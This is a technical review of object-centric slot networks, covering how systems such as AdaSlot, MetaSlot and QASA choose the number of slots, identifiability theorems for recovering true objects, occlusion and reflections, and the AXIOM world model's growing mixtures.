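If things that never vary separately tend to share a slot, a network may merge objects even when it has enough slots to separate them. Klepach, Nikulin and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning*, saw this in simulated videos of a robot arm using a hammer, picking objects out of a bin, and playing basketball and soccer. They expected a slot network called VideoSAUR to separate the arm from the hammer or the ball, but it put them in one slot, even when there were more slots than objects.

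The spare slots mostly duplicated others. The number of distinct slots still rose with $K$, from 2 at $K=5$ to 4 at $K=8$ and 7 at both $K=11$ and $K=15$. But the additional distinct slots didn't reliably separate the things people would name.

Klepach and colleagues blame the lack of variety in the videos. The manipulated object started in a different place in each video, but the arm and the target hardly varied. The researchers had also kept only successful attempts, which probably made the arm and the object move together even more consistently. They conclude that slot networks divide a scene by function more than by geometry. That explanation fits the new-viewpoint result well, but they didn't test it by training on videos in which the arm misses or drops the ball.

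The merged slot was still useful. The researchers wanted to work out the robot's actions from video with moving backgrounds, and choosing the most informative slots recovered about half of the performance lost to those backgrounds. This worked at every value of $K$ from 2 to 15. Treating the arm and the ball as one object apparently didn't matter for imitating the arm, but it would matter to a planner that had to predict what happens when the arm lets go.

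### Charging for each object

The most direct alternative to a fixed $K$ is to let the network infer the number of objects and penalize each one. Attend-Infer-Repeat, which Ali Eslami and colleagues published in 2016, does this with a prior. The network finds objects one after another and puts a box around each. A yes-or-no latent variable records whether there is another object, and the network stops at the first "no". If the prior halves the probability with each further object, then each one adds a penalty of one bit, and an object is worth including only if it improves the description of the image by more than one bit. Fan and colleagues note that boxes are a poor fit for objects whose sizes and shapes vary widely, and later systems mostly use masks.

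GENESIS-V2, published in 2021, divides the image by stick-breaking, a method statisticians also use to construct the Dirichlet process. Every pixel starts out unexplained. The first object takes a share of each pixel, the second takes a share of what is left, and so on until a stopping rule ends the process. In principle, this allows any number of objects up to the maximum.

In practice the slot limit still had a large effect. When Fan and colleagues raised GENESIS-V2's limit from 6 to 33 on COCO, its recall fell from 40% to 11% and its Rand index from 25.4 to 9.7. On MOVi-C, which has computer-generated scenes with up to ten objects, raising the limit from 6 to 11 lowered the index from 39.7 to 26.6. GENESIS-V2 can stop before it reaches the limit, but that isn't enough if nothing makes it do so. The versions tested also used a weaker image encoder than the other models in the comparison.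 A better encoder raised the scores, but GENESIS-V2 remained well behind.

Fan and colleagues' own system, AdaSlot, charges for slots explicitly. It starts with a generous number of them and minimises

$$\text{reconstruction error} + \lambda \times \text{expected number of slots kept}.$$

A small network computes a probability of keeping each slot. The system samples a yes-or-no decision from that probability and removes the rejected slots before reconstructing the image. Keeping a slot improves the objective only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than the per-slot penalty $\lambda$. Zhu and Yuille's objective works the same way for regions, since each region must reduce the rest of the objective by more than the fixed penalty added for it.

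The yes-or-no decision was essential. In one variant, the researchers instead multiplied each slot's mask by its probability. The network could then make all the probabilities tiny, which removed nearly all of the penalty but barely changed the image, because blending depends only on the slots' relative weights. All 24 slots stayed in use, and the Rand index was no better than with a fixed 24 slots.

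The table compares AdaSlot with versions of the same system that use a fixed number of slots. Precision and recall here are percentages of pixel pairs, without the adjustment for chance.

| Data and number of slots | Rand index | Precision | Recall | Best overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 6 | 41.9 | 82.0 | 70.1 | 27.5 |
| COCO, 33 | 20.8 | 91.0 | 26.6 | 24.1 |
| COCO, AdaSlot (up to 33) | 39.0 | 81.9 | 66.4 | 27.4 |
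| MOVi-E, 9 | 76.0 | 77.3 | 87.8 | 25.4 |
| MOVi-E, 24 | 62.0 | 88.1 | 57.8 | 30.5 |
| MOVi-E, AdaSlot (up to 24) | 76.7 | 85.2 | 80.3 | 29.8 |
| MOVi-E, true number for each image | 75.0 | 84.0 | 78.4 | 29.3 |

On both datasets, the penalty undoes most of the splitting that the high maximum number of slots would otherwise cause. On MOVi-E, AdaSlot has the best Rand index and nearly the best overlap, and no fixed number of slots matches it on both. On COCO, it comes close to the best fixed number, which one can only find by trying several and checking the results against labels.

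The last row may be the most informative. Fan and colleagues gave the fixed-slot system the correct number of objects for each image, and it still did slightly worse than AdaSlot, except on MOVi-C, where the two were level. The correct number is therefore not enough to find the right objects, and most of the remaining errors must come from how the network assigns pixels to slots.

CLEVR is another example of a correct count with imperfect objects. AdaSlot's counts matched the true ones almost perfectly, but it assigned the background to the nearest objects instead of giving it a separate slot. The objects' masks therefore included their shadows, and best overlap fell to 22.5%, from 27.4% with a fixed 11 slots. On COCO, AdaSlot divided a girl into her head, T-shirt and glove where the labels had one person. Fan and colleagues consider that division reasonable, and people don't always agree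 on how finely to divide a scene. The researchers also acknowledge that the penalty on slots makes AdaSlot miss more small objects than it would with a fixed 33 slots.

### Selecting slots by other rules

Some newer systems reduce the number of slots without adding a penalty to the training objective. *MetaSlot* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) keeps a shared list of 512 prototype vectors, which it updates throughout training. After an ordinary round of Slot Attention, the system replaces each slot with its nearest prototype. If two slots have the same prototype, it treats them as duplicates and drops one, then runs Slot Attention again, starting from the remaining slots.

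On COCO with seven slots, this raised best overlap from 27.7% to 29.5%. Part of the gain came from removing duplicates, since the score was 28.5% without that step. The improvement was larger for a video model on YouTube clips, where the foreground Rand index rose from 49.0 to 67.3 and best overlap from 30.8% to 33.7%. Best overlap is the more reliable measure, because a method that removes slots is likely to raise the foreground index anyway.

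The prototypes often correspond to kinds of object, with one mostly picking up keyboards, another umbrellas and another people. If two people in the same photograph both match the prototype for people, the system may drop one as a duplicate. In the philosophers' terms, such a rule limits the number of kinds in a scene when it should limit the number of redundant individuals. How often the system wrongly drops an object depends on whether the prototypes also capture differences in position or appearance.

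*QASA* (Ouyang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) selects slots by quality, defined as the proportion of a slot's total attention that falls on patches where it has the largest share of any slot. A slot that holds the ball and little else scores close to 1, while one that never has the largest share scores 0. During training, the system adds slots in order of quality until they cover 80% of the patches, skipping any slot that mostly repeats what the selected ones already cover. Only the selected slots take part in the reconstruction. At test time all the slots compete, and those that win no patches aren't counted.

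The table gives best overlap for QASA and two systems with fixed numbers of slots, DINOSAUR and SPOT. The decoder strongly affects these scores, so the fair comparisons are within each pair of rows.

| System | Decoder | COCO | VOC | MOVi-C | MOVi-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR, fixed | Simple | 27.7 | 39.5 | 39.1 | 35.5 |
| QASA | Simple | 33.6 | 47.3 | 42.2 | 34.6 |
| SPOT, fixed | Transformer | 35.0 | 48.3 | 47.3 | 40.1 |
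| QASA | Transformer | 36.7 | 49.7 | 46.9 | 39.1 |

QASA does better on photographs, but its results on synthetic scenes are mixed. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the synthetic scenes vary little in object count, so a well-chosen fixed number of slots already suits most of them. Quality was the most important part of the selection rule. On COCO, selecting slots for coverage alone gave 25.3%, about the same as no selection, and adding quality raised this to 35.0%. The maximum number of slots mattered much less than in a fixed-slot system. On MOVi-E, raising the maximum from 24 to 64 increased best overlap only from 38.3% to 38.7%.

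### Does a charge for slots conflict with reconstruction?

Ouyang and colleagues built QASA because they think AdaSlot's two goals conflict. Reconstruction favours more slots, while the penalty on slots favours fewer. They give this conflict as one reason why systems that choose their own number of slots had performed much worse than good systems with a fixed number.

The penalty and the fit to the data conflict, as the two parts of any description length do. A penalty that never opposed the fit would have no effect. Pointing out the conflict is a criticism only if a balance is hard to find or gives bad results even when found.

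The balance does look fragile. Fan and colleagues trained AdaSlot on MOVi-E with several values of $\lambda$.

| $\lambda$ | Rand index | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63.0 | 87.4 | 59.5 |
| 0.1 | 75.3 | 84.7 | 78.6 |
| 0.2 | 76.1 | 78.8 | 86.5 |
| 0.5 | 33.5 | 38.0 | 89.3 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 21.2 | 100.0 |

When the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.01, the penalty has little effect and the model splits objects. When it is 1, the model merges the whole scene into one slot. The range of good values is small and changes with the data. A value of 0.5 worked well on COCO but ruined the results on MOVi-E. Raising the maximum number of slots from 24 to 40 with $\lambda$ unchanged also brought back some of the splitting. Like the tolerated error in Mobahi and colleagues' segmentation method, $\lambda$ must be fitted to the labels.

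With a suitable $\lambda$, though, the conflict shows little sign of doing harm. On MOVi-E, AdaSlot matched or beat the fixed-slot system even when that system was given the true number of objects. On COCO, its best overlap was within half a point of the best result with a fixed number of slots.

Much of the lag that Ouyang and colleagues describe seems to have other causes. They compare AdaSlot's published scores with DINOSAUR and SPOT scores from different experiments. With the simple decoder, DINOSAUR reaches 35.5% on MOVi-E in their table, but Fan and colleagues' version of it never exceeded 30.5%. AdaSlot, at 29.8%, was built on that weaker version. When Ouyang and colleagues tested how well a small network could name the objects from the slots, AdaSlot was right 49.3% of the time, ahead of both DINOSAUR (46.9%) and SPOT (45.9%). The order reversed when they used a simpler linear predictor,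 so AdaSlot's slots contain the information in a less accessible form.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower complaint, that a penalty on each slot can work but needs careful tuning for every dataset. QASA's rule uses nearly the same settings across datasets, which is a practical advantage even if the theory behind it is wrong. Its gain over DINOSAUR on COCO also suggests that which slots a system keeps matters, as well as how many.

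### Merging slots, or adding them gradually

Chatzisavvas and colleagues combine slots instead of discarding them. If slots $i$ and $k$ have shares $a_{ij}$ and $a_{kj}$ of patch $j$, their overlap is

$$\frac{\sum_j a_{ij}\,a_{kj}}{\sum_j \left(a_{ij} + a_{kj} - a_{ij}\,a_{kj}\right)}.$$

The system merges the two slots with the largest overlap, recalculates the overlaps, and repeats until no pair exceeds a threshold, which it sets from the overlaps seen during training. The new slot is the average of the old two, weighted by how much attention each had. This resembles merging extra clusters in a fitted mixture model, but it happens during training, so the network can adapt to it.

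Adding merging to DINOSAUR raised best overlap on VOC from 44.0% to 47.8%, and on MOVi-C from 42.4% to 48.4%. Merging only at test time gave about half the gain on VOC. With SPOT, the method reached 49.5% on MOVi-C and 41.4% on MOVi-E, both above QASA.

Another test separates the effect of having fewer slots from the effect of merging them. The researchers switched off redundant slots without merging their contents and scored the result on VOC by category, so that two dogs in one mask count as correct. The score was 51.2%, the same as with no change, while merging gave 55.3%. The improvement therefore came from bringing the information about an object back together in one slot.

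The overlap rule can't repair every kind of splitting. It works when two slots share the same patches. Since the shares of a patch add up to at most 1, the overlap between two slots can't exceed 1/3, which they reach when they split each patch of a region evenly. If one slot holds the ball's white stripe and another the red remainder, with a clean border between them, their overlap is close to 0 and they stay separate. An even simpler rule, from *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026), deletes any slot with almost no attention after training. It would also keep both the stripe and the remainder.

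Moon and colleagues try to prevent the split from forming. Their video model begins training with only two slots, which have to cover large regions. At set points in training, it gains slots by copying those with the highest reconstruction error and adding a little random noise. A slot that already describes its object well has little error, so it is less likely to be copied and have its object split between two slots. They argue that merging slots afterwards may fail because their training objective also pushes different slots apart, even when they hold parts of the same object.

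This approach raised the foreground Rand index by 8.3 points on MOVi-C and by 6.8 on YouTube videos. Because that index penalizes merging only lightly, some of the gain could come from objects that the model never separated. The researchers also still choose the number of slots at which the schedule ends. A slot that covers one large textured object can have a high error for the same reason as a slot that covers two objects, so a patterned rug might receive extra slots before two plain balls that share a slot do.

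## When can a network be proved to recover the true objects?

A slot-based network must recover the true objects if it reconstructs every image exactly, it has no more latent variables than the scene requires, and the objects affect one another's pixels only in simple ways. Researchers have proved several versions of this result since 2023. Real scenes usually violate at least one of these conditions, but the proofs help explain how simplicity penalties work. They show that splitting an object between slots takes extra capacity, so a limit on capacity can prevent it.

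### Different descriptions of the same images

Suppose every image shows a red ball at height $a$ and a blue ball at height $b$. A network could store $a$ in one slot and $b$ in the other, or it could store the average height in one slot and the difference in the other. The decoder can compute both heights from either description and draw the same images, but in the second case each slot describes both balls. Reconstruction error is zero either way, so minimizing it does not favor giving each ball its own slot.

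Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, give the general argument in one line. Let $z$ be the true latent variables and $f$ the process that turns them into an image, $x = f(z)$. Take any invertible function $v$, and consider a model with latents $\hat z = v^{-1}(z)$ and decoder $\hat f(\hat z) = f(v(\hat z))$. Then

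$$\hat f(\hat z) = f(v(v^{-1}(z))) = f(z).$$

The two models agree on every possible image, so more images can't tell them apart, however badly $v$ scrambles the objects.

Restricting either the distribution of the latents or the form of the decoder can rule out the scrambled versions. Much of the earlier work restricted the distribution, often by assuming some version of statistical independence. This assumption suits objects poorly, because the presence of one object can make another more likely. *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a coffee cup, which makes it more likely that there is also a table. The paper restricts the decoder instead.

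They also define what success would mean. A network slot-identifies the scene if, for each true slot $z_k$, there is exactly one learned slot $\hat z_j$ such that

$$\hat z_j = h_k(z_k),$$

where $h_k$ is smooth and has a smooth inverse. The learned slot then contains everything about one object and nothing about the others. The definition allows the network to put the red ball in either slot, and to measure its height in any units. It excludes the average and the difference, because each of those depends on both balls.

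### Compositionality and irreducibility

Both conditions that Brady and colleagues place on images use the Jacobian, a table of how much each pixel changes when each latent changes slightly. It has one row per pixel and one column per latent. The rank of a group of rows is the largest number of them that can be chosen so that none is a linear combination of the others. It measures how many latent dimensions are needed to describe small changes in those pixels.

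Compositionality means that each pixel depends on at most one slot. Different pixels can belong to the ball as it moves, but in any one image no pixel depends on both the ball and the box.

This isn't enough to define an object, because a single slot could still hold both the ball and the box. Irreducibility excludes that case. Whenever someone divides an object's pixels into two groups, $S_1$ and $S_2$, the ranks of the groups must add up to more than the rank of the whole:

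$$\text{rank}(S_1) + \text{rank}(S_2) > \text{rank}(S_1 \cup S_2).$$

The excess is information that both groups need. Here are the Jacobians of three candidate objects, each with two latents:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\\0&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\\1&-1\\3&-3\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In $A$, the top two pixels depend only on one latent and the bottom two only on the other. Each pair has rank 1 and the whole has rank 2. Since $1+1=2$, $A$ is reducible, so by this definition it is two objects. In $B$, both latents affect every pixel, but the top pair depends only on their sum and the bottom pair only on their difference. The ranks are again 1, 1 and 2, so $B$ is also two objects. In $C$, any single pixel has rank 1 and the other two together have rank 2. However we divide the pixels, $1+2=3$ exceeds the total rank of 2,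 so $C$ is one object.

The same arithmetic explains why a ball with a white stripe counts as one object. Suppose its latents are its height, the colour of the stripe and the colour of the remainder. The stripe's pixels depend on the height and one colour, so they have rank 2, and so do the remainder's. The whole ball has rank 3 rather than 4 because both parts depend on the same height, so they can't be separate objects. Brady and colleagues connect this to the Gestalt law of common fate, which holds that people group things that move together.

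An object with several properties must also cover more pixels than it has properties. Otherwise all its rows are independent, the ranks add, and the object is reducible. A distant ball that covers only three or four pixels might therefore not qualify.

### Why a slot can't hold parts of two objects

Brady and colleagues prove that a network slot-identifies the scene if its encoder and decoder invert each other exactly, its decoder is compositional, and its slots match the true ones in number and size. Their theorem assumes that the true images are compositional and irreducible, and that different latents always give different images. Objects' properties can be correlated in any way, as long as every combination remains possible.

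The proof is by contradiction, and a small case shows how it works. Suppose a scene has two objects, each with three pixels, two latents and the same Jacobian $C$, so the network has two slots with two latents each. The true and learned latents are invertible functions of each other, so any group of pixels has the same rank in the true Jacobian as in the learned one.

Now suppose one slot draws pixels from both objects. If it draws all of one object and even a single pixel of the other, those pixels have rank $2+1=3$, but the slot has only two latents. So it must draw only part of each object, and the other slot must draw the rest. Because the slots share no latents, the ranks of the two parts of an object add. The network then needs three latents for an object that has two, and six for the whole scene. It has only four, so it can't reconstruct every image, which contradicts the assumption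 that it does. The same counting rules out a split, in which two slots share one object.

This argument depends on limited capacity. If each slot had three latents instead of two, the wrong division would fit exactly. One slot could draw one pixel of the first object and two of the second, the other slot could draw the rest, and the network would store some information twice. Splitting an object uses more latents than necessary, but that doesn't worsen the fit when the network has latents to spare.

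The theorem takes the number and size of the slots as given, so it doesn't determine how many objects there are. It shows only that the slots will end up with the right contents. Lachapelle and colleagues' results have the same limitation, and leave open whether a network could learn the right grouping of latents from data.

To test the theorem, Brady and colleagues trained 180 small networks on artificial data with two, three or five slots. Besides reconstruction error, they penalised

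$$\sum_{n}\sum_{j<k}\left\|\frac{\partial \hat f_n}{\partial \hat z_j}\right\|\left\|\frac{\partial \hat f_n}{\partial \hat z_k}\right\|,$$

which is zero only if each pixel $n$ depends on at most one slot. Networks that made both quantities small recovered the true slots, even when the objects' properties were correlated.

This penalty takes too much computation to use in training on images, so the researchers only measured it for three existing designs, including Slot Attention. The images showed two to four simple shapes. Networks with low reconstruction error and little overlap between slots generally matched the true objects better, although they weren't trained to reduce the overlap. These networks had 64 latents for scenes that needed at most 20. The spare capacity let slots also hold information about other objects, which the decoder apparently ignored. A network's masks can therefore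 look clean even when its slots partly mix information from different objects.

### Letting objects interact

Compositionality is too strict for ordinary scenes. If a shiny cube reflects a cylinder, some of the cube's pixels depend on both objects. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) therefore allows objects to interact, but requires these interactions to be simpler than those between parts of the same object. For example, a car can move without changing the street around it, but its front and back halves have to move together.

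They measure the complexity of an interaction with derivatives. Let $a$ be a latent of one object and $b$ a latent of another. If no pixel depends on both, the latents don't interact. If a pixel's brightness is $a+b$, the interaction is first-order, and the effect of changing $a$ doesn't depend on $b$. If the brightness is $ab$, that effect does depend on $b$, and the interaction is second-order. If the brightness is $a^2b$, the interaction is third-order. In general, an interaction has order at most $n$ if every derivative of order $n+1$ that involves both latents is zero.

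Interaction asymmetry holds if, for some $n$, different objects interact with order at most $n$, while no object can be divided into two parts that interact with order at most $n$. This must still hold when we rewrite an object's latents as combinations of one another. Otherwise $B$ would count as a single object, even though rewriting its latents as a sum and a difference divides it into two such parts.

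At $n=0$, the principle is equivalent to compositionality plus irreducibility. At $n=1$, it covers the additive decoders that Lachapelle and colleagues studied, which draw a separate picture from each slot and add the pictures together:

$$\hat f(\hat z) = \sum_k \hat f_k(\hat z_k).$$

Brady and colleagues prove that the principle makes the objects identifiable for $n$ up to 2, given some technical conditions, and conjecture that it does so for every $n$. The proof relies on the decoder allowing only simple interactions between slots. If a network split an object between two slots, its decoder couldn't reproduce the more complex interaction between the object's parts, so it would reconstruct some images incorrectly.

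Additivity isn't enough without complexity inside the objects. Suppose two lamps cast overlapping glows, and the only latents are their brightnesses, $a$ and $b$. The image is $aP + bQ$, where $P$ and $Q$ are fixed pictures of the glows. It is also

$$(a+b)\,\frac{P+Q}{2} + (a-b)\,\frac{P-Q}{2},$$

which is just as additive but mixes the lamps. Lachapelle and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring each object to affect the image in a sufficiently nonlinear way. Movement usually does so, since a pixel changes as a ball arrives and changes back as it leaves.

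Additive and ordinary decoders were trained on pictures of two balls, with ten random starts each. The scores measure how well each learned block of latents predicts one ball's position, where 100 is perfect.

| How the balls move | Ordinary decoder | Additive decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Up and down only | 70.6 | 91.5 |
| In two dimensions, independently | 53.9 | 92.2 |
| In two dimensions, with correlated positions | 78.1 | 99.9 |

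Both decoders reconstructed the images well, so the ordinary one did find the kind of mixed descriptions the opening argument predicts. In the up-and-down case, the training images never showed both balls in the upper half of the picture, and only the additive decoder could draw that combination.

### Charging for capacity in bits

In a real scene, nobody knows how many latents the objects have or how complex their interactions are. Brady and colleagues therefore replace both limits with penalties. Their 2024 network minimises

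$$\text{reconstruction error} + \alpha \times \text{interaction penalty} + \beta \times \text{capacity penalty}.$$

The interaction penalty is computed from the decoder's attention weights, which add up to 1 across the slots for each pixel. The penalty is the product of the weights for each pair of slots, summed over pairs and pixels. A pixel with its attention split equally between two slots adds 0.25, one with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 adds 0.09, and one with all its attention on a single slot adds nothing.

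The capacity penalty comes from the variational autoencoder, a standard type of network that makes its latents noisy. Instead of one number for each latent, the encoder outputs a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the decoder receives a random draw from it. The penalty compares this curve with a fixed one that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each latent, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL term, is

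$$\frac{1}{2\ln 2}\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\right)\ \text{bits}.$$

The KL term is the average number of extra bits needed to send a draw from the encoder's curve with a code designed for the fixed curve. A latent with $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$ for every image takes 0 bits and carries no information. If a latent stores the ball's height with $\sigma=0.1$, and its mean varies enough between images to keep the overall variance at 1, the KL term averages $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. Each halving of $\sigma$ adds another bit. With a suitable value of $\beta$, the KL term and the reconstruction error are the two parts of a description length.

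The KL term applies to individual latents, not to slots or objects, but it still discourages splitting an object across slots, for the same reason as in the rank argument. If the ball's stripe and remainder are in different slots and both must encode the ball's height to the same precision, the network uses 6.6 bits for what one slot could store in 3.3. Unlike the limit in the 2023 theorem, this penalty doesn't require knowing the right number of latents, because unused latents add nothing to it.

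### Which penalty does the work?

Brady and colleagues trained the network with each combination of penalties, using three random starts. The Sprites dataset has simple shapes that rarely overlap, on a black background. CLEVR6 has scenes with up to six CLEVR shapes, which cast shadows and reflect one another.

The interaction score is the percentage of the total influence on a pixel that comes from its most influential slot, averaged over pixels. It is 100 if each pixel depends on only one slot. The adjusted Rand index, also out of 100 here, measures how closely grouping pixels by their most influential slot matches the true objects.

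| Penalties | Sprites, interaction score | Sprites, Rand index | CLEVR6, interaction score | CLEVR6, Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 80.5 | 54.8 | 92.7 |
| Interaction only | 73.8 | 82.8 | 51.6 | 79.2 |
| Capacity only | 92.8 | 92.6 | 80.3 | 96.6 |
| Both | 95.0 | 93.6 | 83.8 | 96.5 |

The capacity penalty alone adds 35.8 of the 38.0 points that both penalties together add to the interaction score on Sprites, and 25.5 of the 29.0 points on CLEVR6. This is surprising because the interaction penalty targets overlap between slots directly, while the capacity penalty only counts bits. Brady and colleagues found that training with the KL term also lowered the interaction penalty, even when they left that penalty out of the objective. A likely reason is that overlapping slots tend to store the same information twice.

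The interaction penalty adds a little once the capacity penalty is in place. The gain of 2.2 points on Sprites is only slightly larger than the variation between runs (a standard deviation of up to 1.7 points), but the gain of 3.5 on CLEVR6 is more convincing. Without the capacity penalty, the interaction penalty helped on Sprites but not on CLEVR6. The theory predicts that it won't be enough by itself, because a network with spare latents can store an object's position twice and draw the object's parts from separate slots without overlap. Such a split would raise the interaction score and lower the Rand index. On CLEVR6 both scores fell, so the penalty may also be hard to optimise on its own, though the Rand index varied widely between runs.

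In theory, neither penalty prevents merging. If one slot holds every object, no pixel attends to two slots, and the KL term is the same wherever the bits are stored. Brady and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the KL term, but report that merging didn't occur in their experiments. One slot could probably have held every object, since each slot had 32 latents on Sprites and four shapes with about five properties each need only 20. Something else must have kept the objects apart, perhaps the network's design or the way training proceeds.

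The experimental setup also helped the network considerably. The network had five slots for up to four shapes on Sprites and seven for up to six on CLEVR6, so the results don't show whether the capacity penalty would leave a large number of spare slots empty. Brady and colleagues set both weights to 0.05 because that value worked well, and used the two scores on validation images to select models. Labels therefore influenced the result, as they did with AdaSlot's penalty per slot.

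For comparison, Slot Attention with a decoder that draws each slot separately scored 91.4 for interaction on Sprites and 95.3 on CLEVR6. Its higher score on CLEVR6 came partly from failing to reproduce the reflections. A perfect interaction score would be wrong for a scene where some pixels depend on two objects.

### Occlusion

When the red ball passes behind the blue box, the pixels along the border between them depend on both objects, which violates compositionality. When the box hides the ball completely, many positions of the ball produce the same image, so no network can recover the true position from that frame. A theorem that requires different latents to give different images therefore doesn't apply.

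Additive decoders can't represent occlusion, because adding a picture of the ball to a picture of the box in front of it makes the ball show through. Lachapelle and colleagues left occluded images out of their two-dimensional data for this reason. Most slot networks instead use masks that compete for each pixel, which lets the box cover the ball. But because the masks compete, each slot's contribution depends on the others, so these decoders aren't additive and the proof doesn't cover them.

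Moderate occlusion may not matter much in practice. Brady and colleagues' 2023 images included some overlapping shapes, and their measures still predicted which networks would find the objects. Complete occlusion is harder. To keep a hidden object's slot from switching to a visible patch, *iSEE* (2026) compares the slot's attention with its past attention and pauses updates until the object reappears. This uses information from earlier frames, which the single-image theorems leave out.

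Other views of the scene can also supply the missing information, since a ball hidden from one camera may be visible to another. *Identifiable Object Representations under Spatial Ambiguities*, by Kori, Toni and Glocker, combines slots from several views and gives an identifiability guarantee for scenes with occlusion and ambiguous viewpoints.

That work follows an earlier method that restricts the distribution of the slots. In *Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention*, Kori, Locatello and colleagues (2024) sought guarantees that would hold for slot networks on large images. Their version of Slot Attention assumes that the slots, taken together, follow a mixture distribution. They prove that this assumption makes the slots identifiable without labels, up to a defined set of equivalent solutions, and support the result with tests on two-dimensional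 data and high-resolution images. The guarantee depends on the assumed mixture, and the results of Cai and colleagues are a reason for caution about how closely real objects follow one.

### Reflections, shadows and glass

Reflections and transparent objects violate compositionality because they make one pixel depend on two objects. Interaction asymmetry allows this, but the proved cases are still narrow. At $n=2$, a pixel can depend on the product of a latent from one object and a latent from another, but not on the more complicated combinations that a curved, shiny surface can easily produce.

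Shadows and tinted glass may be easier. Both multiply the light from the surface behind or beneath them, and taking the logarithm of each pixel turns the product into a sum. Lachapelle and colleagues note that their theorem still applies after a known, reversible transformation like this. It could then cover a ball's shadow moving across a fixed tabletop, but not a shadow that falls on a second moving object, because that shadow's shape would depend on where both objects are.

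Brady and colleagues' 2024 network handled reflections better than this theory guarantees. With both penalties, it reproduced the reflections in CLEVR6 and removed most of the unnecessary overlap between slots. A network trained with a penalty on interactions between slots can still use one if it improves the reconstruction enough, whereas a decoder that draws every slot separately can't represent it.

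### Identical objects and new combinations

Two identical red balls violate the assumptions even when both are in full view. Swapping their positions changes the true latents but not the image, so the image doesn't determine the latents. Lachapelle and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem excludes this case. Brady and colleagues expect that theirs could be extended to ignore the order of the slots, which seems plausible because the order of identical balls doesn't matter.

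Training images also often show only some combinations of objects. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) extends the 2023 theorem to data in which each object takes all its possible values but many combinations never occur. The network still recovers the objects in scenes like those it has seen. An additive decoder also produces the right image for new combinations, but the encoder may fail to recover the right slots from that image.

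To help the encoder handle new combinations of objects, Wiedemer and colleagues also train it on scenes the system generates. The system mixes slots from two training images, draws the resulting scene and trains the encoder to recover the mixed slots. In scenes with two shapes, ordinary Slot Attention scored 0.99 out of 1 for recovering familiar combinations and 0.81 for new ones. An additive decoder raised the score for new combinations only to 0.83. Adding the training on generated scenes raised it to 0.92, and also removing the randomness from the slots' starting values raised it to 0.94. These images had no occlusion, and they warn that mixing slots at random could produce absurd scenes in richer data, such as one with two backgrounds.

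Correct slots also don't establish how the objects affect each other over time. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports a consistent lack of evidence that object-centric methods help identify causal mechanisms.

### Objects that always move together

If a robot arm holds a ball in every frame, the arm's position fixes the ball's. The possible combinations of the two positions then form a thin line within the space of all combinations. Lachapelle and colleagues' theorem and the 2024 theorem both exclude such data, because they allow objects to be correlated but require them to vary at least slightly in relation to each other.

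The rank test gives a definite answer if we describe the data in the most compact way, with one shared position. Suppose the arm and the ball each have a colour that varies as well. Each then has rank 2 and the two together have rank 3, as with the stripe and the rest of the ball, so by this test the arm and the ball are a single object. Klepach and colleagues' network, which put an arm and a ball in one slot, may therefore have been close to the right answer for its training videos, in which the arm always succeeded.

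Gaps in the data cause a different failure. Suppose a red ball and a blue ball are either both near the top of the picture or both near the bottom, and never in between. A network could then use one slot for the red ball in the high scenes and for the blue ball in the low ones, and still reconstruct every scene perfectly. The theorems exclude this by requiring that any two scenes in the data be linked by a continuous series of others. When Lachapelle and colleagues trained additive decoders on data with such a gap, the decoders recovered the balls' positions less accurately.

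## What happens when a world model adds and merges parts as it learns?

A world model that adds and merges parts as it learns can adjust its number of objects and rules, but each merge affects what the model learns next. The proofs that slot networks recover the true objects take the number of slots as given. AXIOM, a system that learns simple video games from pixels, instead adds a part whenever no existing part explains an observation well enough, and regularly merges some of the parts that make similar predictions. Other systems represent their world models as programs and add or remove objects and rules by rewriting the code.

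### Four mixtures

*AXIOM* (2025) describes a world model made of four mixture models. The first treats each pixel in the image as five numbers, three for colour and two for position, and assigns it to one of up to 32 slots. Each slot is a bell curve over those five numbers, so it describes a patch of roughly one colour around one point.

The second mixture sorts the slots into types by colour, width and height. Two identical red balls have separate slots but share a type, so what the model learns about one applies to the other. The third mixture is a collection of motions, such as a ball in free flight or a paddle moving left. Each motion is a linear rule for calculating an object's next state from its current one, and any object can use any motion.

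The fourth mixture describes interactions, and each component represents a kind of event. One component might represent a ball that moves down, hits a paddle and switches to moving up. This component covers the ball's position, velocity and type, the distance and type of the nearest other object, the player's action, the reward, and the motion that follows. Given the current situation, the mixture predicts the reward and each object's next motion.

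Slots correspond to individuals and types to kinds, while motions and interactions function as laws. AXIOM limits each of these separately. A second red ball needs another slot but not a new type, and it needs no new motion if it moves like the first.

### When to add a component

All four mixtures grow by the same rule. For each new observation $y$, AXIOM calculates the log of the probability density that each existing component gives it, averaged over the uncertainty in that component's parameters. It then compares the highest of these scores with the threshold

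$$\log p_0(y) + \log \alpha.$$

Here $p_0(y)$ is the prior predictive density, the density a new, empty component would give the observation. The constant $\alpha$ controls how readily the mixture grows. If the best score reaches the threshold, the observation joins the component with that score. Otherwise AXIOM creates a new component, unless the mixture is already at its maximum size.

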